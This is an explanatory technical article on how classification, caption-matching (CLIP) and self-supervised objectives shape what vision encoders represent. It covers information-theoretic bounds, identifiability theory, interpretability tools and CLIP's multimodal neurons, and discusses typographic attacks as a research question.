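# How the training objective shapes what a vision model learns and which attacks work on it

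## Three ways to train a vision model, and what counts as a concept

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns something useful, such as a label, a search result or an answer to a question. Engineers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a network whose internal settings are random and choose a quantity to minimise, called the training objective, which determines what the model is scored on. An algorithm then adjusts the settings, image after image, until that quantity is small. Most vision models in use are trained with one of three kinds of objective. Classification scores a model on giving each image one label from a fixed list. Caption matching scores it on pairing images with the text that accompanied them on the web. Self-supervision uses images alone and scores the model on a puzzle made from the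 image itself, such as filling in a missing part.

The choice of training objective may affect a model's security as well as its accuracy. In 2021 OpenAI reported that handwritten words in a photograph could often fool CLIP, its caption-matching model. It connected these typographic attacks with multimodal neurons, which respond both to a thing and to its written name. If the objective produces such neurons, it also determines some of the model's weaknesses, but if the neurons come from the training data or the size of the network, changing the objective might not remove this weakness.

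### Encoders and embeddings

All three objectives train an encoder, the part of a system that turns an image into a list of numbers. The usual encoder is now a vision transformer. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard form. The transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder adds one more list, the class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the whole image. All the lists then pass through a stack of layers, in which components called attention heads move information between patches. The common "base" size has 12 layers, and each list holds 768 numbers.

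The list of numbers the encoder outputs for the whole image is its embedding. No one assigns meanings to the individual numbers in advance, and embeddings can be interpreted mostly through their geometry. If two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, the encoder represents the two images as similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists after scaling each to length one, which ranges from −1 to 1.

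### Classification training

Suppose a photograph shows a blue coffee mug on a desk, with an invented brand name, Kestrel, printed on its side. In classification training a person has already given the photograph one label from a fixed list, say "coffee mug". ImageNet, the dataset behind much of this research, has 1,000 such labels and 1.28 million training images. A final layer on top of the encoder gives each label $k$ a score $s_k$, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label $y$ is just the negative logarithm of its probability:

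$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad L_{\text{class}} = -\log p_y$$

A model that gives "coffee mug" a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The loss depends only on this probability, so the word Kestrel, the desk and the colour of the glaze matter only so far as they help the model get the label right. Caron and colleagues criticise labels in general because they often reduce everything in an image to one concept from a predetermined list.

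### Caption matching

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replacing the list of categories with captions. They collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from words and names in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to write out each caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted which words occur in the caption, ignoring their order, learned ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Training the network to match captions to images instead made learning another four times as efficient.

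CLIP therefore has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length and can be compared directly. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i\cdot t_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(t_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}\right]$$

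The left-hand term is small when image $i$ lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when caption $i$ lies closer to its own image than to the other images, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns along with its other parameters, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. If the correct caption has similarity 0.30 and a rival has 0.25, the correct one is about twice as probable at $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value, and almost 150 times as probable at 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed.

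For the mug, the right answer is whatever text appeared beside the photograph. On a shop's page that may have been "Kestrel stoneware mug, blue", and on someone's blog "Monday again". The model has to pick that text out of all the captions in the batch, which for CLIP was 32,768. Another caption that fits the mug just as well still counts as wrong.

Each half of this loss is the cross-entropy from classification training, with the captions in the batch standing in for the labels. Radford and colleagues point out that every training step amounts to a new classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The trained model can then classify images using any list of labels without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a coffee mug.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and chooses the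 label whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples. Using a sentence template instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

### Self-supervision

Self-supervised methods dispense with both labels and captions, and differ in the puzzle they set. One widely copied puzzle comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, who call their method SimCLR. From each of $N$ images it makes two random crops and distorts them, which gives $2N$ pictures. For a pair $(i,j)$ cut from the same image, the loss is

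$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. This is CLIP's formula with a second crop in place of the caption. One crop might contain the handle of the mug and the other the letters "Kest", and the right answer is to match them against the $2(N-1)$ crops that came from other photographs.

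The distortions help define the task. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph tend to share a range of colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. When they increased the random colour changes from one-eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

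Caron and colleagues removed the comparison with other images altogether. Their method, DINO, works by self-distillation: it trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, which is a slowly moving average of the student's own past settings. Both produce a probability distribution over $K$ categories that have no names and no meaning at the start. The teacher receives two large crops of the photograph. The student receives these and several small ones, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy between their outputs for every pair of different crops:

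$$L_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,\,x_2^g\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\; x'\neq x} -P_t(x)\cdot\log P_s(x')$$

Here $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$ are the large crops, $V$ is the set of all crops, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's distributions. Given a small crop of the handle, the student is trained to match the distribution that the teacher assigns to a crop showing most of the mug. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, but two adjustments to the teacher prevent this. Subtracting a running average of its outputs stops any one category from dominating, and a low temperature stops the outputs from becoming uniform.

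A more literal puzzle is to restore what is missing. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of the patches, pass the rest through the encoder, and have a small second network, the decoder, predict the pixels of the hidden ones. With $M$ as the set of hidden patches, $x_p$ the true pixels of a patch and $\hat{x}_p$ the predicted ones, the loss is the mean squared error, up to a constant:

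$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\lVert x_p-\hat{x}_p\rVert^2$$

They hide so much because a single missing patch is easy to guess from its neighbours. For the mug, the model must predict the exact brightness of each missing pixel, including those in the letters, so a plausible mug with a different name on it would count as an error. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that Meta released in 2023, is used in most of the comparisons with CLIP. It combines self-distillation across crops with a form of masked prediction in which the target is the teacher's output for the hidden patch instead of its pixels.

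### Where to look for a concept

Apart from the labels in classification training, none of these losses specifies concepts, so researchers have to look for them in the trained network. The simplest place to look is a single neuron, meaning one number in the network's internal activity. OpenAI used two techniques to study neurons in CLIP. One collects the images from a large dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. The other, feature visualisation, starts from an arbitrary image and alters it step by step to increase the neuron's activity. Most neurons were easy to interpret in the version of CLIP that OpenAI examined.

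A neuron does not always correspond to a single concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata recalls the best-known counterexample, a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. A concept would then correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A researcher can find a candidate direction for a concept such as stripes by comparing the network's activity on striped and unstriped images, but this method finds only the concepts the researcher thought to look for.

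Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get the whole list without naming anything beforehand. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on both CLIP and DINOv2. The input is $x$, the 768 numbers that the encoder holds for one patch at a late layer. A small network, itself called the encoder of the autoencoder, expands them into $n = 24{,}576$ feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the original numbers from these:

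$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the feature values, pushes most of those values to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. As a result, each patch is described by a few active features out of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the vision model's activity, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A person names a feature by looking at the patches that activate it most and deciding what they have in common, so the name may be wrong.

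Recent results cast doubt on whether this detour is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons in language models give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both results concern text. Cammarata makes the argument for images, and attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons of early classifiers to faults in their architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This matters for comparing objectives, because the number of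 concepts an observer can name in a model may depend heavily on its architecture.

The fourth instrument, the linear probe, tests the encoder's output rather than its parts. In the usual protocol, as Chen and colleagues describe it, researchers keep the encoder fixed, train a linear classifier on its output using labelled examples, and treat accuracy on new images as a measure of the quality of the embeddings. Probes are easy to run and to compare across models, but they measure only what a linear classifier can separate. He and colleagues got 73.5% on ImageNet from a linear probe of their masked-patch encoder, and 81.0% after also retraining the encoder's last block. A rival encoder trained by contrasting crops scored higher than theirs on the linear probe but lower once even one block was retrained. Probe scores can also mislead about how well an encoder will perform in later use. Brown,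 Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that a caption-matching encoder beat a self-supervised one on an ImageNet probe by 73.0% to 61.5%. After they joined each encoder to a language model and trained the two together, the self-supervised one answered questions about images slightly better, scoring 49.3% against 47.5%.

### Three senses of having a concept

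Much confusion in this field comes from treating these instruments as if they all measured the same thing. For example, someone might claim that a model "has" the concept of the Kestrel brand.

It may mean that the information is present in the embeddings, so that a probe trained on the embeddings of mug photographs, sorted by brand, can pick out the Kestrel ones. This is evidence about the encoder only if the probe is simple, because a powerful enough network could extract the brand name from the raw pixels.

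Or it may mean that the concept has its own feature, a neuron or an autoencoder feature that is active for Kestrel mugs and inactive otherwise. Information can be present without such a feature. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet they could not find a San Francisco neuron or a neat breakdown of the city into units for "California" and "city". A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because, for example, an autoencoder trained on ImageNet is unlikely to learn a feature for something that ImageNet rarely shows.

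The strongest claim is that the model's output depends on the concept. A feature can be active without later layers using it, so establishing dependence requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues run one layer's activity through the autoencoder and record the part that the reconstruction misses. They then change the value of one feature, rebuild the activity, add the missing part back so that nothing else shifts, and compare the model's output before and after. For a photograph of a blue jay, turning down a CLIP feature for blue feathers changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, and a classifier that labels each region of a picture relabelled the beach as earth and water but left the rest of the scene nearly unchanged. They chose these cases by hand, so the trials show that such dependence exists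 and can be tested, but not how common it is.

Whether a model depends on a concept must be judged separately for each output. CLIP's zero-shot classifier and a linear probe trained on CLIP use the same image encoder, yet Radford and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points lower on most datasets. The embeddings held information that the probe used and the zero-shot classifier did not. This matters for attacks because writing a false name on the mug does harm only if the word changes the model's answer, however clearly a probe can read it.

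### Why finished models are hard to compare

Public models trained with different objectives usually also differ in their data, size and architecture. If we downloaded a caption-matching model and a self-supervised one and applied the instruments above to both, any of these could produce the differences we found. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original CLIP went through 400 million image-caption pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion samples, while the original DINO went through 1.28 million images 300 times, or 384 million samples. Training took about 73,000 hours for CLIP and 1,000 for DINO on the same type of processor. DINOv2 used 142 million images, according to *EA-Swin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, which is closer to CLIP's total but still smaller. Those images were also curated differently from CLIP's, so the two models'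 training data would differ even if the number of images were equal.

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO models from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. On an ImageNet probe, the released CLIP scores 79.5% and the released DINO 76.1%, but the matched models scored 65.8% and 66.4%. On a test of telling car models apart, CLIP led by about 20 points in both the released and the matched pairs. Comparing only the released models could not have shown what caused either gap, but the matched results suggest that the ImageNet gap was probably due to data and scale and that the car gap comes from training on captions.

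Matching is difficult because it is not obvious what to hold equal. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, caption matching processes one crop of each image, while the self-supervised method processes ten, two large and eight small. Training both on the same number of images would therefore take unequal amounts of computing, and the researchers chose to equalise the computing and let the number of images vary. The objective also cannot be cleanly separated from the data, even in principle, because captions are data too. When Liu and colleagues trained their two models on identical images, one also received ten million pieces of text, most of which people had written about the images.

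## What each objective rewards a model for representing

Trained models differ in many ways at once, so it helps to work out in advance which differences the objective should cause. Training rewards an encoder only for representing features that lower the loss. For losses that match pairs, information theory can quantify this reward, and theorems describe what an ideal encoder would keep and discard.

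### The loss as a measure of shared information

Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing narrows down another. For an image $x$ and its caption $y$ it is

$$I(x;y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

When the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of candidates. If each caption names one of eight equally common kinds of product, and its photograph shows which one, the caption and photograph share 3 bits.

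Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the contrastive loss the form that SimCLR and CLIP later adapted, and connected it to mutual information. If $N$ is the number of candidates in the batch and $L$ is the loss in bits, then

$$I(x;y)\ \ge\ \log_2 N-L$$

A guessing game shows why. Take an image and its caption, add $N-1$ captions drawn independently, and shuffle them. Let $d$ be the position of the true caption. The loss is the average cost of the probabilities that the model assigns to the right position, and no probabilities can do better on average than the uncertainty $H$ that remains about $d$ once the image and all the captions are on view:

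$$L\ \ge\ H(d\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_N)=\log_2 N-I(d;\,x,y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

The term $\log_2 N$ is the uncertainty about $d$ before seeing the image or the captions. The captions alone give no information about $d$, because the true one is drawn from the same distribution as the others. Comparing the image with the captions gives at most $I(x;y)$, because the image shares information only with its own caption. So $L\ge\log_2 N-I(x;y)$, which rearranges to the bound. The same argument covers the caption-to-image half of CLIP's loss.

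The argument also applies to the embeddings, because the model computes its scores from them alone. If the loss is 10 bits below $\log_2 N$, the two embeddings must share at least 10 bits of information. The original derivation relied on an approximation, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved the bound without it.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the ideal score for a candidate is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, the probability of the caption given this image divided by its probability in general. The word "photo" barely raises the score because it fits nearly every image, but a rare brand name legible in the picture can make its caption thousands of times more likely than usual.

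### A worked example in bits

Suppose a shop sells goods from 4,096 brands, each brand makes the same eight kinds of product, and all combinations are equally common. Every photograph shows the brand name printed on the product, and every caption gives the brand and the kind, as in "Kestrel mug". The name is worth 12 bits and the kind 3, so image and caption share 15 bits. An encoder that represents only the kind can rule out about seven captions in eight, and must spread its probability over the rest. The lowest losses that different encoders could reach are these:

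| What the encoder represents | Loss in a batch of 256 | Loss in a batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 bits | 15.0 bits |
| Kind of product | 5.0 bits | 12.0 bits |
| Brand name | 0.06 bits | 3.1 bits |
| Both | 0.01 bits | 0.8 bits |

At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, an encoder that already recognises the products can reduce its loss by another 11 bits if it learns to read the names. The loss cannot reach zero because, on average, one other caption in the batch describes the same product equally well.

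A loss cannot be negative, so $\log_2 N$ also caps what the bound can certify, at 15 bits for CLIP and 8 for a batch of 256. A model can still, in principle, learn any distinction from small batches, because the ideal score is the same at every batch size, as Poole and colleagues note. In practice, small batches barely reward fine distinctions. Once an encoder in the example represents the names, learning the kinds lowers the loss by a further 2.3 bits in the large batch but only about 0.05 in the small one, where two products of one brand rarely appear together. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, observed the same effect in training. The part of the loss that spreads embeddings apart stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required doubling the batch. By their estimate, 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion.

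Classification training has a lower ceiling, because an image and one of 1,000 labels share at most 10 bits of information. In the shop, where the label is the kind of product, the image and label share 3 bits, and the brand name contributes nothing because every brand makes every kind. If Kestrel and the other brands each made only one kind, the name would identify the label, and a classifier could get all 3 bits by reading it, without using the handle. So classification can reward reading too, but only when the text helps predict the label.

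In self-supervision with two crops, the name helps an encoder match the crops only if both contain it. If each crop independently has a 30% chance of including the whole name, both include it in 9% of pairs, so the name provides $0.09\times 12\approx 1.1$ bits on average. When both crops include the name, they show the same letters in the same typeface, so the encoder can match them by shape. A caption contains the same word, "Kestrel", whether the mug shows it in capitals, script or someone's handwriting. Caption matching therefore rewards an encoder for treating all of these alike, which is much closer to reading.

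The bound does not apply to the masked-patch objective, which has no candidates to choose between. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits, compared with about 10 in a class label, and that models which reconstruct every detail use capacity on all of it. The letters then contribute to the loss in proportion to the pixels they occupy. An encoder can reduce that loss by learning to predict how a half-hidden K continues, and perhaps by learning that "rel" follows "Kest", but connecting the word with anything outside the picture helps little.

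Caption matching therefore rewards a model for reading printed text far more than the other objectives do, provided that captions repeat that text. If only 9% of the shop's captions gave the brand, the name would be worth about 1.1 bits, no more than in the two-crop case. The reward for reading depends as much on the share of web captions that repeat printed text as on the loss function.

### What an ideal encoder would keep

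The bound concerns amounts of information. A separate line of theory asks which information an encoder ends up with, under the heading of identifiability: whether training can recover the hidden factors that generated the data. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, treat an image as the output of an unknown function, $x=f(c,s)$. The distortions used in training, known as augmentations, never change the content $c$ but may change the style $s$, which gives a second view $\tilde{x}=f(c,\tilde{s})$. They consider an encoder $g$ that minimises

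$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert_2^2-H(g(x))$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely the embeddings spread out. The contrastive loss approaches this form as the number of comparison images grows. The theorem states that, at the minimum, $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the embedding holds all of the content and none of the style. The first term removes anything that differs between the views, while the second keeps everything they share, because discarding any of it would leave the embeddings less spread out than they could be.

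"Content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which may not be what a person would call the subject of the picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise keeping this in mind in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. If crops often cut off the writing on a mug, the writing counts as "style" in their sense, and an ideal encoder would discard it.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the theorem to pairs of different types, such as an image and a caption. Each side now has its own generating function and its own private factors:

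$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde{s},m_2)$$

The ideal encoders again recover $c$, which is now the content that image and caption always share. They discard $m_1$, for example the lighting in the photograph, and $m_2$, for example the phrasing of the caption. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to CLIP and to the individual tokens of a caption, and also concludes that the optimal encoders keep only the information common to image and caption.

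Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on computer-generated scenes, each with a caption giving the object's shape and rough position and, less reliably, its colour. The image encoder captured shape and position well once its embedding had three or four dimensions. It mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, however large the embedding. Two results departed from the theorem. The encoder also captured the object's colour when the embedding was large enough, although the captions matched it only loosely. And the caption's phrasing, which the theorem predicts will be discarded, could still be recovered with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five phrasings. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete choice, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

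Printed names are also discrete, and captions repeat them only some of the time, so the theorem does not cover them. The colour result suggests that contrastive training would encode them anyway. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive training can encode any shared factor, even one that is shared only some of the time.

Both theorems also allow $h$ to be any invertible function, so an encoder could satisfy them even if every number in its embedding mixed brand and product. The theorems concern whether the embedding contains the information, not whether a concept has its own neuron.

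### Easy features can crowd out others

An experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how far practice can fall short of the theorem. They rendered seven objects with coloured lights and backgrounds, and trained encoders with various augmentations. None of the augmentations changes which object is shown, so the object's identity is always content and an ideal encoder would keep it. With small crops as the only augmentation, a linear classifier on the embeddings identified the object 14% of the time, which is chance for seven objects, while the background colour was perfectly recoverable. Accuracy on the object was 42% with colour distortion alone and 100% with both augmentations.

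The theorem cannot explain the first result, because cropping leaves both the object and the background colour unchanged. The encoder kept the background colour, which was easier to learn, and dropped the object. Adding colour distortion made the background colour useless, and the encoder then represented the object again. *Feature Dropout* (2022) proposes that augmentations in general help by stopping one feature from suppressing others, and not only by teaching the encoder what to ignore.

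Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can suppress any given feature completely and still reach the same minimum loss as one that distinguishes the feature's values. The proof assumes independent, evenly spread features and an unlimited number of comparison images. For example, if encoding colour alone distinguishes every image from every other and fills the embedding evenly, also encoding shape cannot lower the loss.

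They also trained 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, and shape and texture worse. With the same objective and images, a high temperature $\tau$ led encoders to learn colour at the expense of shape and texture, and a low temperature had the opposite effect. In a more severe case of suppression, Chen, Luo and Li added an easy signal of fewer than 15 bits to small photographs, and the encoder ignored the photographs altogether.

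*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when several encoders minimise the loss equally well, the one a model learns depends on the bias of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, towards simple solutions. The paper analyses a linear model, for which the theory is tractable. If the labels are "dog" and "cat" and some of the animals are fluffy, a contrastive loss that pulls together all images with the same label has some minimisers that still distinguish fluffy dogs from smooth ones in new images, but the minimiser with the smallest weights retains nothing about fluffiness. In simulations, the model first learned the distinction and later lost it. Without labels, the simplest minimiser drops harder features if the embedding is too small or if the augmentations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. Adding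 the labelled and unlabelled losses together avoided both problems. The linear model is much simpler than CLIP, but it shows that training does not necessarily remove a distinction the loss fails to reward, and that whether it does depends on the training algorithm.

### Information alone explains too little

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, raise the more basic objection that maximising mutual information does not by itself make a representation useful. They trained encoders to match the top half of a handwritten digit to its bottom half. Some of these encoders were invertible by design, so the input could always be reconstructed from the output. Such a network preserves all the information in its input whatever its weights, so the true mutual information cannot rise during training. Yet a linear classifier on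 its output became steadily more accurate. They then trained another invertible network to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. This network also maximises mutual information, but a linear classifier did worse on its embeddings than on raw pixels, where it gets about 85%. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file keeps all the information in the image, but a linear classifier could do little with it.

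Other experiments in the same paper support this. More flexible scoring functions gave tighter estimates of the information but worse embeddings. When Tschannen and colleagues held the estimate fixed and varied the architecture, a convolutional network clearly beat a fully connected one, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained on labels. The bound also fails if the wrong candidates are not drawn independently, and practitioners often deliberately choose similar ones. When van den Oord and colleagues drew the wrong candidates for a speech model from the same speaker, its embeddings became slightly better at identifying speech sounds (65.5% against 64.6%).

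These experiments were small and used half-digits, but the argument from invertible networks holds at any scale, and it rules out mutual information as a full explanation of what a model learns. It affects the worked example less, because the figures there are losses rather than amounts of mutual information. CLIP's simple scoring rule explains much of what "information" seems to explain. CLIP scores a pair by a dot product, so it can lower its loss only by arranging the embeddings so that a dot product picks out the right caption, which a scrambled encoding of the brand name would not help it do.

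There is also a limit to how many bits anyone can verify in a real dataset. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound on mutual information estimated from $N$ samples can exceed the order of $\log N$. The 12 and 3 bits in the shop example are assumed, and nobody has comparable figures for the web.

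The identifiability theorems apply only to the global minimum with unlimited data, and they assume that the number of content factors is known. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to methods without comparison images, such as DINO. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, add that earlier theorems assume either that all factors vary equally between two views or that some do not vary at all, whereas real training often uses crops of just a few pixels. They derived a modified loss that allows different factors to vary by different amounts. It recovered more of the lost information on ImageNet, but accuracy on later tasks fell. This fits Tschannen and colleagues' argument that keeping more information does not by itself make an embedding more useful.

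### Predictions

The theory is too idealised to settle what a real model contains, but it does commit itself to several results that experiments can check.

1. With the images and the architecture held fixed, an encoder trained on captions should recognise printed names better than one trained on crops, and the gap should be widest when the typeface changes or the writing is by hand.

2. Removing the captions that repeat printed text should remove most of that advantage, even though the loss stays the same. A self-supervised encoder should in turn get better at reading if its training images contain lettering large enough for two crops to share. If it catches up with caption matching, the training images deserve much of the credit that the objective has been getting.

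3. A picture of a mug and a picture of the word "mug" can both appear beside captions containing that word, so caption matching should bring their embeddings together. Crops give no comparable reason to do so, and labels give one only if words in the training images predict them. This is the condition for a typographic attack. It does not require a single neuron that responds to both, and the theorems give no grounds for expecting one.

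4. Caption-trained encoders should be weak on what captions leave out, such as the angle of an object or the direction of the light. Self-supervised encoders should be weak on whatever their augmentations disturb, and changing the augmentations should move the weakness.

5. Classifiers should blur differences within a label that captions would mention. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) offers early support for a lasting difference of this kind. It compares encoders first trained on captions or on labels, and then trained further on the same fine-grained categories. The caption-trained encoders relied more on the key points that annotators had marked on each object, and less on the background.

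6. Where printed words are easy to use and informative, they should weaken the representation of the objects they appear on. The size of this effect should change with temperature, batch size and architecture even when the objective does not. If those settings turn out to matter more than the choice between captions, crops and labels, then knowing a model's objective would reveal little about its concepts.

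## Neurons in CLIP that respond to a thing and to its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of its written name. In theory, training on caption matching should lead CLIP to represent a picture of a mug and a picture of the word "mug" similarly, but the theory gives no reason to expect a single neuron to respond to both.

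Goh and colleagues took the term from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person, however that person is presented. One responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. It also responded to photographs of her disguised as Catwoman, as *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) recounts. The closest match in CLIP is a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

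CLIP's image encoder receives the word "spider" in a picture as pixels, like everything else in the picture. Training aligns the outputs of the image and text encoders, so a photograph is expected to match its typed caption, but the loss has no term for words inside images.

### How the researchers inspected neurons

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined. They focused on a mid-sized version, RN50x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. The encoder's last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons. To study a neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most, feature visualisations, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text.

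Feature visualisation works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because it tends to blend them into nonsense or to show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to recognise the theme, and then searched for the image $x$ that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

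$g(x)$ is the activity of the earlier layer, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from it, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how strongly each part of the earlier layer affects the neuron, so the second term favours the theme only where it helps activate the neuron. With different themes, the method can produce a facial expression or a word for the same emotion neuron.

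These techniques mostly show what activates a neuron strongly. To see how a neuron behaves the rest of the time, Goh and colleagues divided its range of activation into equal bands and sampled the same number of images from each. Cammarata then sorted more than 1,500 images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

### What the neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64–88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated but individually recognisable things. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures rest on their own judgement. They do not report how many neurons respond to both pictures and words, and an interpretable neuron may respond to only one of the two.

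Researchers grouped the neurons by hand into families. In the family for people, the neuron for Jesus Christ responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Dozens of neurons represent emotions. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the one for surprise responds to slang such as "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when they are mostly covered. Other families cover brands, religions, holidays, art styles and colours. The neuron for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

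Typographic neurons respond to spelling. One detects "-ing" at various sizes and in rotated text, and its activation seems to fall roughly with the number of letters that separate a string from that ending. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help the model represent words it cannot fully read. So CLIP responds to at least two things in writing, the letters and the meaning of the word.

Region neurons respond to a place's name, architecture, clothing, wildlife and famous people, and many respond to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. To estimate how common they are, Goh and colleagues checked which five words, shown as images, activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five were explicitly geographic. This count leaves out neurons whose words are only indirectly regional, such as "hockey" for Canada. Including these, they estimated the share at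 about 4%, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

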